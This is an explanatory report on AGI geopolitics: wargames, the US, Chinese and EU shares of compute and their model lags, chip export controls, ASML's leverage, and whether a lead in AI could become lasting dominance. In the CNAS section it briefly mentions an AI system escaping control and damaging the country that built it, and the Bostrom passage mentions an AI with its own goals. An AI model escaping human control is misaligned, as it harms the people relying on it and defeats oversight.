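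Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that US officials began planning for AGI in 2022 and held exercises in the White House Situation Room that played American and Chinese moves against each other. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended. They might be better evidence of how officials would behave than any public game, because some of the players held the relevant government jobs.

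### How far to trust the results

Games are better for finding missing plans than for predicting outcomes. If experienced advisers can't say how they would verify a company's claim to have built AGI, that is a problem whether or not China ever announces a $200 billion programme. A government can check whether it has the staff and legal powers to verify such a claim. Shenk and colleagues draw similarly practical conclusions from their exercise, such as the need for better monitoring of how dangerous AI capabilities spread and earlier warning of disease outbreaks.

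Scenarios and games can also expose assumptions that people didn't know they were making. In *Two Moonshots*, advisers disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they meant different things by AGI. Another assumption, that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage, made some of them more aggressive. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that a country would have to turn AGI into wealth and power before it could dominate anyone, and that this might not always work. A game that awards victory to the first team to reach AGI leaves out that step.

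CNAS divides the rivalry into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. It adds that these phases may be hard to tell apart if nobody knows exactly when AGI arrives. Games tend to remove this uncertainty, because a facilitator has to tell the players what has happened. Real leaders might spend months arguing over whether a rival had crossed any threshold, and they could start a crisis over a system that didn't exist.

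The results also depend on who plays. A former official, an AI researcher and a student may understand the same threat differently, and Americans playing Chinese leaders may rely on the same mistaken ideas the game is meant to test. Repeating the game doesn't correct this if the organisers keep inviting similar people and using the same rules.

The format of these games favours short transitions. A two-hour crisis can test a first reaction, but it can't reproduce twenty years of elections, alliances and slow industrial change. Players also have little reason to build trust with a rival they will never meet again. The many races in these games are therefore weak evidence about a transition lasting decades, in which governments would have more time to make mistakes and to learn from them.

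A more direct test would give several groups the same starting position and rules but different speeds of AI progress. Within each group, a separate team would play each power, ideally with people who know its government well, and the organisers would count attacks, agreements and broken promises. The results would still come from a game, but they could show whether speed changes how people play it. CNAS recommends a narrower exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

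### Europe's small part

The EU has its largest role in *The Plateau*, a scenario from a Brussels think tank. The EU catches up because American and Chinese companies stop pulling ahead. In *Big AI*, by the same authors, progress continues, computing power decides who leads, and internal divisions hold Europe back. The two scenarios suggest that Europe's chance of remaining a pole depends heavily on how long the most advanced AI keeps improving.

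Other scenarios give Europe a smaller role. RAND's grid sorts futures by whether the United States or its adversaries gain power, so Europe can appear as an ally in its "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies" but has no outcome of its own. *AI 2027* is a story about Washington, Beijing and one American company. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, Europe's most valuable asset is ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the machines needed for advanced chips. Chinese agencies attack ASML's networks and Chinese firms hire its former staff, but no European government uses the company to bargain with the United States or China.

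The games have a similar bias. *Two Moonshots* has only an American team. TIME's account of the Paris game describes a race between the United States and China and mentions no European team. A designer could test whether Europe could make a difference by letting a European team restrict sales of chip-making machines, offer data centres to one side or refuse to join an embargo, then seeing whether the other teams changed their plans.

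*AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day exercise that looked at the transition from a smaller power's position. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held it with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. The report urges governments to start preparing for the most difficult scenarios immediately. A country that can't win the race has to ask different questions, such as whose AI it would depend on and what it could offer in return. The EU would need to answer the same questions, although it is far larger than Canada and controls a part of the chip supply chain that both superpowers want.

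## How is AI power divided among the United States, China and the European Union?

How equal the United States, China and the European Union look in AI depends on which resource one counts. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, which has about twice as much as all of Europe. But the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, and a Dutch company is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

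### Computing power

Researchers often measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of arithmetic. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. RAND's *Is Europe ready for the rise of AGI?* puts Europe's share at 5%. The EU's own share is probably lower, because *Compute Forecast*, by the scenario project Europe 2031, starts from the same 5% and counts Norway and Britain as part of Europe.

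The Chinese figure is the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of roughly 2 million, or 12% of Stanford's world figure. That is close to the estimate from customs records. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems.

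A chip's location, owner and user can all be in different countries. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A Microsoft data centre in Sweden counts towards Europe's share by location, but Microsoft is subject to American law. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that most leading developers rent their chips, so ownership doesn't show who uses them either. Counting data centres is even less informative because they vary so much in size. The United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, but they range from small server halls to Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

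These shares can change fast. If the world's stock of compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as it has since 2022, about 70% of it is less than a year old. If a country with 10% of the total added no chips, its share would fall to 3% in a year. Today's shares therefore mostly reflect who could buy chips in the past year or two, which is why rules on chip sales matter so much.

### How far behind are China's models?

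A country's lag in AI is usually measured by how long ago the leading country had a model as good as the follower's best. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets similar results from its own tests. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

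CAISI gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and assumes that the chance of success depends on the difference between the two. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task, so the American model's odds were about 14 times the Chinese model's.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro did as well as American models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some whose questions aren't public, so developers can't train for them. On one of these, which asks a model to rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI is part of the US government, so it isn't a neutral tester, but it checked that it was running V4 Pro properly by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on a public test.

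By contrast, Stanford's report found that the performance gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). But a small gap in scores can correspond to a long lag. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 5% below GPT-5.2 on Epoch's index, yet OpenAI's o3 had passed DeepSeek's score in April, more than seven months earlier.

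The argument resumed in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model beat its American rivals in a test of web-page coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the release as having reset the race overnight. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier on Epoch's index. On an index from the company Artificial Analysis, the lag was only 1.2 to 1.6 months. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that second index, so it measures everyday usefulness more than general ability.

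Scaling01 also estimated how long China would need to reach the level the United States has already reached. On current trends, Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, in about March 2027. That is a gap of 11 months, or just under nine if one extrapolates from the fastest-improving Chinese companies. This figure matters more to a government planning its security, because it estimates how long a rival will be the only one with a given capability. But it is much less certain, because it extrapolates a trend and relies on a converted score for Mythos Preview. All these estimates predate the release of GPT-6, so the gap may have widened since.

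Open models also lag behind closed ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps control of it. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. This lag doesn't measure the gap between China and the United States, because American companies release open models too, and some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed. The four-month average also covers only 2026, whereas the seven-month average for China goes back to 2023.

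A lag in one skill also doesn't establish a general lag. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested only the ability to attack computers. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best American models did in 20 tasks on average. UK AISI and CAISI didn't convert the difference into months. The simulated network also had no defenders, so the results don't show how either country's models would do against a well-guarded one.

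### Why a large gap in compute produces a small gap in models

If American compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the United States reached China's current level about 20 months ago. China's models are only five to eight months behind American ones, so Chinese companies are doing much better than their share of chips would lead one to expect.

Developers that follow have an easier task than the leader, which has already shown what works. Chinese developers can also train their models on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation. Anthropic says it has traced such attempts to Chinese laboratories, though nobody outside those laboratories knows how much the attempts helped. National compute totals also exaggerate the difference between individual companies. According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories, so an American developer may have trained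 its best model with a small part of the country's chips.

The gap would matter more once both countries had equally good models. The United States could then run about seven times as many copies as China, and if AI was doing the research, that would mean seven times as many researchers.

### Export controls and China's own chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. It later restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip it had approved for China. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire argued that the controls should stay because Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, can't catch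 up with Nvidia.

The decision could have a large effect, because an H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, and a million of them would provide more computing power than all the chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026. But shipments stalled pending regulatory approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion as Chinese companies looked for domestic alternatives.

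Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are several times as powerful, so Huawei's output would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's would have that of 23 million, a ratio of about one to 25. Huawei's newest chip does half as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

A shortage of memory is the immediate limit on Huawei's chip output. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and with only Chinese-made memory its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. As Chinese memory production grows, the weakness of the chips themselves will become the main problem. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them, can't buy the most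 advanced lithography machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as its Taiwanese rival TSMC. Huawei plans to make up for this by stacking circuits vertically, but not before 2030.

Huawei's chips are better for some uses than their arithmetic speed alone would indicate. Memory speed often limits how fast a model can write its answer, and Huawei's and Nvidia's chips may offer about the same memory speed per dollar if Huawei's costs around $20,000. Huawei also connects 384 chips into one fast system, compared with Nvidia's 72. But Nvidia's software is more mature and gets more performance out of each chip.

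The American lead in chips isn't secure either. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, so a blockade of Taiwan would cut off Nvidia's supply as well. However, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

### Electricity, money, people and use

China's clearest advantage is electricity. In 2024 it generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours, more than the United States (about 4,400) and the EU (about 2,700) combined. National totals don't show how much power a new data centre could get or how soon, but China has been adding power stations and transmission lines much faster than the other two. Electricity can't make up for a lack of chips, but China's advantage would matter more if it could make or buy enough of them, or if power shortages held back data centre construction in the United States.

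American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), which summarises the Stanford report. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* puts this at about 12 times China's private investment. These figures exclude much of China's spending, because the state directs so much of its capital. One new national fund is worth around $138 billion, though it also covers semiconductors, quantum computing and other fields. Revenue is harder for a government to replace than private investment. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which leaves them less to spend on the next model.

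China also produces more AI research, including 41% of the top papers in Stanford's count. Citations are a poor guide to who can build the best systems, because leading companies now publish less. Where researchers work may be a better guide. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 47% of the top researchers at a leading 2022 conference had earned their first degree in China. Of the whole group, only 28% worked in China, while 42% worked in the United States. The American advantage depends on foreign researchers choosing to come and being allowed to stay.

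Adoption figures are the hardest to compare, because each government measures adoption differently and none measures how much work AI does. In the United States, 22% of firms reported using AI in August 2026. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found 20% in 2025, but left out firms with fewer than ten employees. China's internet agency counts people rather than firms, and reported 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025.

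| Measure | United States | China | EU or Europe | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute | 72% | About 10% | About 5% of the world total, for Europe | Epoch AI; RAND for Europe |
| Lag of best models | None | About 5 to 8 months, May to July 2026 | 6 to 12 months, late 2025 | CAISI and scaling01; RAND for Europe |
| AI chips made in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia, made mainly in Taiwan) | 880,000 (Huawei) | No comparable company | Epoch AI |
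| Electricity generated, 2024 | 4,400 TWh | 10,000 TWh | 2,700 TWh | Public statistics |
| Private AI investment | $285.9 billion | About a twelfth of the American level, plus state funds | Well below the American level | Caixin Global; King's College London |
| Top researchers working there, 2022 | 42% | 28% | Fewer than in either | MacroPolo |
| Use of AI | 22% of firms, August 2026 | 515 million people, June 2025 | 20% of firms with ten or more staff, 2025 | Official surveys |

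### Is China trying to build AGI?

China may not want the same thing from AI as the United States, though most of these comparisons assume that it does. CNAS examined China's policies and found that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but isn't the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. CNAS offers four interpretations of the evidence and thinks China's approach is a messy mixture of all four.

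Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say that AGI is their goal, but the government's main published targets are for how widely AI is used. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A country with that aim can do well with cheap models that are six months old, especially if it also leads in manufacturing and robots. China's shortage of chips would still limit how many people could use those models heavily.

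If CNAS is right, American policymakers who picture an all-out Chinese race to AGI are partly responding to something that isn't happening. This should reassure them only a little, because China could change its priorities much faster than it could build chip factories. Beijing could decide to concentrate its compute in one AGI project within weeks, and outsiders might not find out for some time, even though the two governments agreed in May 2026 to set up a channel for talks on AI.

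### Is the EU a pole?

ASML is the EU's best claim to be a power that neither Washington nor Beijing can safely ignore. It is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which are essential for making almost all of the world's AI chips. TSMC needs them to make Nvidia's best chips. Europe 2031 estimates that half of the world's capacity in these machines could produce 390 to 430 gigawatts of AI compute between 2026 and 2031. Europe expects to host about 21 gigawatts by then, or about a twentieth of that amount.

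Europe would find it difficult to use that position against another power. The Dutch government, not the EU, decides whether ASML may export a machine, and under American pressure it has never let China have the most advanced type. The machines also contain important American parts, including the light source, so Washington could retaliate. Even if sales of new machines stopped, the existing ones in Taiwan would keep running, at least until they needed servicing. ASML could therefore give Europe considerable influence over a transition lasting decades but very little over one lasting a year.

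The EU's second source of influence is its market. It has about 450 million people and an economy roughly as large as China's at market exchange rates. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Few companies would want to give up the European market, though they can release a product there later or in a weaker form. But the Act doesn't cover military and national security uses, so it doesn't regulate the systems that would matter most in a crisis. Enforcement also requires people who understand the models. The EU's AI Office has €46 million in funding, according to RAND, while Britain's AI Security Institute has £100 million.

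Europe also has a serious developer in Mistral, a Paris company in which ASML invested €1.3 billion in 2025. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored about the same on Epoch's index as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had seven months earlier, a lag similar to China's. But China has at least four companies working near the frontier and its own chip industry, whereas the EU would have little left if Mistral failed or an American company bought it.

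According to Europe 2031, announced projects would raise European capacity from around 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031, with sites of a gigawatt or more in France and Portugal. Europe's share would rise to 8% in 2028 and then fall to slightly above 5%, because other regions are building too. The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 proposed up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. All five together would need about 8% of the chips that Nvidia is expected to make in 2026.

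Much of Europe's computing also depends on Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which hold most of the European cloud market. In a serious dispute, the US government could order them to restrict their services, and European governments couldn't replace them quickly. The EU's 27 governments each control their own defence. Only France has nuclear weapons, most members rely on the United States through NATO, and any one government can usually block a common foreign policy. American or Chinese planners may need to consider what France, Germany or the Netherlands would do, but they can often deal with each country separately.

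The EU is a pole in trade and regulation, but not yet in security or advanced AI. It has enough money, skilled people and industrial importance to become one in either, but it would need joint control over ASML's exports, much more compute under European ownership, and a way to decide quickly on defence. The full RAND report, *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), recommends a more modest first step, in which the European Commission would order a report on preparing for AGI, ideally within six months, and present it to the heads of government. RAND warns that otherwise Europe may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic marginalisation.

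### Other states and the companies

Europe 2031's default forecast is that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will together have around 11% of the world's compute, more than Europe. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have the money and energy for very large data centres, but they need American permission to buy the chips. India has little compute of its own, but other powers already have to take it into account because it has nuclear weapons, a huge market and many of the world's software engineers. Taiwan and South Korea make the essential chips and memory, which gives them at least as much leverage over the supply chain as the Netherlands has, but both depend on the United States for their defence.

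The AI companies aren't states, so they can't be poles, but they control resources that most governments lack. Five companies own more of the world's AI compute than every government and company outside the United States combined, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Yet American courts and police can reach their staff, offices and most of their data centres. A company could become a power in its own right if the US government came to depend so heavily on its AI that the government could no longer enforce the law against the company.

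## Would a lead in AI grow into lasting dominance?

The United States is months ahead of China in AI models and much further ahead in chips, but neither lead lets it dominate China or Europe. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that a lead of this size could become overwhelming during a takeoff, which he called a decisive strategic advantage.

Bostrom compared the length of the lead with the length of the takeoff. If takeoff lasts a few weeks and the leading project is a few months ahead, it will have superintelligence before any other project begins its takeoff. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and those behind can copy those in front. He thought a takeoff of months or a few years could have either outcome.

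### What a seven-month lead is worth

Suppose that takeoff consists of ten doublings of capability, and that a follower takes the same path seven months behind the leader, which is China's average lag since 2023. The leader's greatest advantage then depends on how long takeoff lasts:

| Length of takeoff | Leader's greatest advantage in capability |
|---|---|
| Six months | About 1,000-fold, because the leader finishes before the follower starts |
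| One year | 57-fold |
| Five years | 2.2-fold |
| Twenty years | 1.2-fold |

The leader's advantage is temporary in every row. If progress levels off after ten doublings, the follower catches up seven months after the leader reaches the plateau. A leader that wanted lasting dominance would have to act before then, perhaps by disabling rival data centres or forcing other governments to accept inspections. It would have to rely mostly on the factories and weapons it already had, because seven months is too short to build many new ones.

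A government might not use its lead to dominate others even if it could. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945, and it did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Bostrom discussed this case but thought an AI with goals of its own would have fewer reasons to hesitate than a government.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country could reach the same position just by growing faster, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. The United States produces about 26% of world output. The table shows how long a country with that share would take to reach half of world output, and then 90%, at different rates of growth:

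| Leader's yearly growth | Growth elsewhere | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 7 | 21 |
| 100% | 3% | 1.6 | 5 |
| 30% | 20% | 13 | 40 |

For the leader's share of world output to grow from 26% to 90%, the ratio of its output to everyone else's has to rise about 26-fold, from 0.35 to 9. If the leader grows at 20% a year and the others at 3%, the ratio rises by 16.5% each year (1.20/1.03). If the leader grows at 30% and the others at 20%, it rises by only 8.3%, so the leader takes about 40 years, almost twice as long, although its own economy is growing faster. By then the other countries would be rich, producing more than a thousand times as much as they did at the start, but they would have only a tenth of the world's output.

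Leaders have rarely grown much faster than followers for long. In the best-known recent example of a large gap in growth, the follower was ahead. China grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades after 1978, largely by adopting technology that others had invented. A leader could sustain a gap like those in the table only if something kept its growth ahead of everyone else's for years.

Davidson's candidate is accelerating growth. After AGI, output could pay for more labour in the form of chips and robots, which would produce more output. In the simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy:

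dY/dt = k · Y², which gives Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k · Y₀ · t)

Y is output, Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. Suppose one country produces twice as much as another, so it starts out growing at 4% a year while the other grows at 2%. After 20 years it produces six times as much, and after 24 years 26 times as much. Under the equation, the larger economy's output becomes infinite in year 25, which is impossible, but the widening gap before then illustrates the argument. For one country to end up with nearly everything, Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

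If countries trade freely, growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. In Davidson's equation, a country with a quarter of world output would fall behind if the other countries traded with one another, because their combined economy would be larger and grow faster. A leader would therefore need more than half of world output before it could pull away. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share, because Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. But Britain started from a very small share and, on standard estimates, peaked at about a tenth, so it never had to overtake the rest of the world combined.

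Lasting dominance looks more plausible for a coalition than for a single country, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. If they stopped sharing advanced AI with authoritarian countries, their combined economies could outgrow those countries' economies. Europe would then be on the winning side, but as a member of an American-led bloc rather than as an independent power.

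Europe might also worry that a bloc it joined would later split and leave it behind. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology, or AI systems that enforce a promise never to split again, could reassure them. A single country wouldn't face this problem, because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

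Cutting off trade would hurt the leader too, since no country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to reproduce decades of work by ASML before it could expand its own chip production. But if every country lost two thirds of its output, their shares of world output would stay the same, and an economy that doubled every year would make up the loss in about 19 months. A government might accept that loss if it expected permanent dominance in return, although voters would have to tolerate lower output until the economy recovered.

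Growth on Earth must eventually run into limits, and followers could then catch up. Davidson suggests that a leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space while still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would have an enormous advantage. This would happen at the very end of a transition, if it happened during one at all.

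### What closes the gap

Davidson thinks the strongest objection to his argument is that followers can copy the leader. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, helped competitors, because a published graph showed that the model performed better when it used more computing power to answer. Rivals can also learn methods from published research, use open models, and train their own models on the outputs of closed ones, which is called distillation. Spies and hackers can steal what companies don't publish or sell, and buyers can take apart chips and robots to see how they work.

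A lead has much less effect if followers copy each advance after a fixed delay. Suppose the leader starts growing at 100% a year and the rest of the world does the same seven months later. The leader's share rises from 26% to about 34% by then and stops rising. If the growth rate is 20% instead, the share reaches only 28%. To reach 90% in five years, as in the table, the leader would have to keep everyone else from copying its advances for that whole period.

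This protection weakens if growth keeps accelerating. If economies doubled every month, a seven-month lag would cut the follower's size relative to the leader to 1/128 of what it was at the start. Copying also spreads knowledge but not chips, so a Chinese company that stole a complete American model would still need hardware to run it.

Secrecy could become easier once AI does the research. In a LessWrong discussion of Davidson's essay, *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply, because no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could join a company staffed by AI. The commenter thinks it would be easier to prevent AI systems from leaking than to prevent leaks by people across a whole industry, and expects a leader deep in an intelligence explosion to be much harder to hack. The commenter concludes that even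 a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

This is a good argument about research secrets, but AI companies also have to sell products. Davidson expects American AI companies to compete for foreign customers, because AI is worth more when it can direct workers and machines, and most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States. An American system might show German workers how to make better robots in existing German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation of robots, also in Germany. The US government could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose revenue, and perhaps the customers too, to Chinese competitors.

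Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He doesn't know how likely such an effort is. He says a small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AI might make one, for example. A democracy would find it harder, because companies, allies and many voters would lose from it.

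### When small leads compound

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models a contest between a leading and a following bloc. It tracks two gaps between them, one in how good their AI is and one in how widely they use it, both on a logarithmic scale. Each gap tends to shrink as the follower copies and invests. But wider use gives the leader experience that improves its AI, and better AI encourages wider use. If each gap would shrink by 20% a year on its own, both will grow if each adds more than 20% of its size to the other every year, and shrink if each adds less. The leader could therefore pull away without an intelligence explosion, especially if it spent its profits on hardware that the follower couldn't afford.

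Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with head starts of three to 24 months. The blocs tended to converge in about a fifth of them, however long the head start was. A longer head start mostly made the divergence more extreme. When capital moved quickly to wherever it earned most, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46% of simulations with a three-month head start and 62% of those with a 24-month one.

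These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The rate at which the technology gap changes on its own was equally likely to take any value from −0.3 to +0.5 a year. In more than 60% of the simulations, the gap would therefore widen without any other force. Those simulations produced 96% of the 100-fold gaps. A range based on the view that technology gaps usually shrink would produce far fewer. The model also leaves out alliances and most other political responses.

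The simulations are more useful for comparing responses. Sytsma tested restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure, starting when its income was five times the follower's. Without restrictions, about 80 simulations with no intelligence explosion had reached a 100-fold gap. The strongest restrictions prevented that gap 93% of the time. In simulations with an explosion, they prevented it only 12% of the time, though acting earlier helped. A follower probably could not impose such restrictions on a country five times as rich unless it controlled something the leader needed, as the Netherlands does with chip-making machines.

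### Invention or adoption?

Bostrom and Davidson both focus on the country that develops advanced AI first. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the countries that rose were usually those that spread a general-purpose technology most widely, whether or not they had invented it. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to the many American mechanical engineers who brought machine tools and interchangeable parts into one industry after another. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, and Ding points out that American industry as a whole adopted computers more widely.

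His explanation is the supply of people with ordinary engineering skills. A few laboratories can invent a technology, but thousands of firms need competent staff to adapt it to their own work. Daniels and Chang (2021), in *National Power After AI*, similarly argue that when an innovation spreads widely, relative power shifts according to how well states adapt to it. On this view, China's government has good reason to set targets for AI use, which matter more to it than AGI does. A country could be half a year behind in models and still gain on its rivals if its factories used AI better.

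AI that automates research could weaken Ding's argument. A country normally needs decades to train enough engineers, but if AI could do their work, the country could rent the skills it lacked. Whoever controlled the AI could then decide which countries got those skills. New inventions might also arrive faster than countries that were behind could adopt the old ones.

Ding's historical cases are few and lasted decades, so they are weak evidence about a takeoff of months. They seem a better guide to a twenty-year transition, in which old equipment and legal liability would still slow adoption. A country that automated research but changed little else could have thousands of excellent designs but few factories ready to make them.

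### From AGI to national power

CNAS argues that AGI would add to a state's power only where it did valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS lists five ways AGI could affect the balance between the United States and China. The most familiar is faster growth and greater productive capacity.

Another is influence over the global information environment. If people around the world relied on one country's AI for news, advice and software, that country's government could affect what they learned and which services they could use. CNAS therefore wants the United States to offer other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy and doesn't limit their choices unnecessarily. Such influence may not win people over, though. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon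 expects AI propaganda to have much the same effect as social media, which has left democracies more divided and less trusting. If he is right, a government might find it easier to weaken a rival's society than to make it obedient.

The third mechanism is new military capabilities. The remaining two, loss of control over the AI and AI's political effects, could easily weaken the leading country. An AI system that escaped control might first damage the country that built it. Rapid job losses could turn voters against their government or make them unwilling to support allies abroad. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion the effects on society. Growth calculations leave out both mechanisms, so they probably overstate how likely a lead is to turn into dominance.

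The importance of each mechanism would change as AGI developed. While the United States and China are still pursuing AGI, beliefs about its effects can already change budgets and alliances. If only one country has it, the growth and military mechanisms could work in that country's favour, but it would also be the first to face loss of control and social disruption. Once both have it, the advantage depends more on how well each uses it. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if a follower could still close the gap.

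### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

In the past, a country with ten times its neighbour's output could usually conquer it. Nuclear weapons changed this, because they let a weak state destroy a strong one's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but is quite secure against invasion. He compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where size and strength usually win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker.

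A leader in AI would escape this situation only if it could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before launch, or intercept nearly all of them afterwards. Missile submarines survive by hiding in the ocean, and mobile launchers by moving. AI might find both by combining faint signals from many satellites, underwater microphones and other sensors. It might also coordinate missile defences far better than existing systems.

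Fearon thinks that neither would work reliably against a well-prepared opponent. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. If there were 200 targets and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, it would have a 13% chance of destroying them all. Even with a 99.9% chance of destroying each target, there would be an 18% chance that at least one survived, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities.

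Nobody could test such an attack in advance, so even a very capable AI would struggle to estimate its chance of success. The defender could also make the task harder with decoys. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be intractable for any computer. If submarines could be detected anywhere in the ocean, Russia could move its missile submarines into Lake Baikal, and the United States could move its own into Lake Superior.

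Cyberattacks might disable a rival's nuclear weapons or stop orders from reaching them. Fearon suggests disconnecting nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks and sending orders using strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Damage to communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival recovered.

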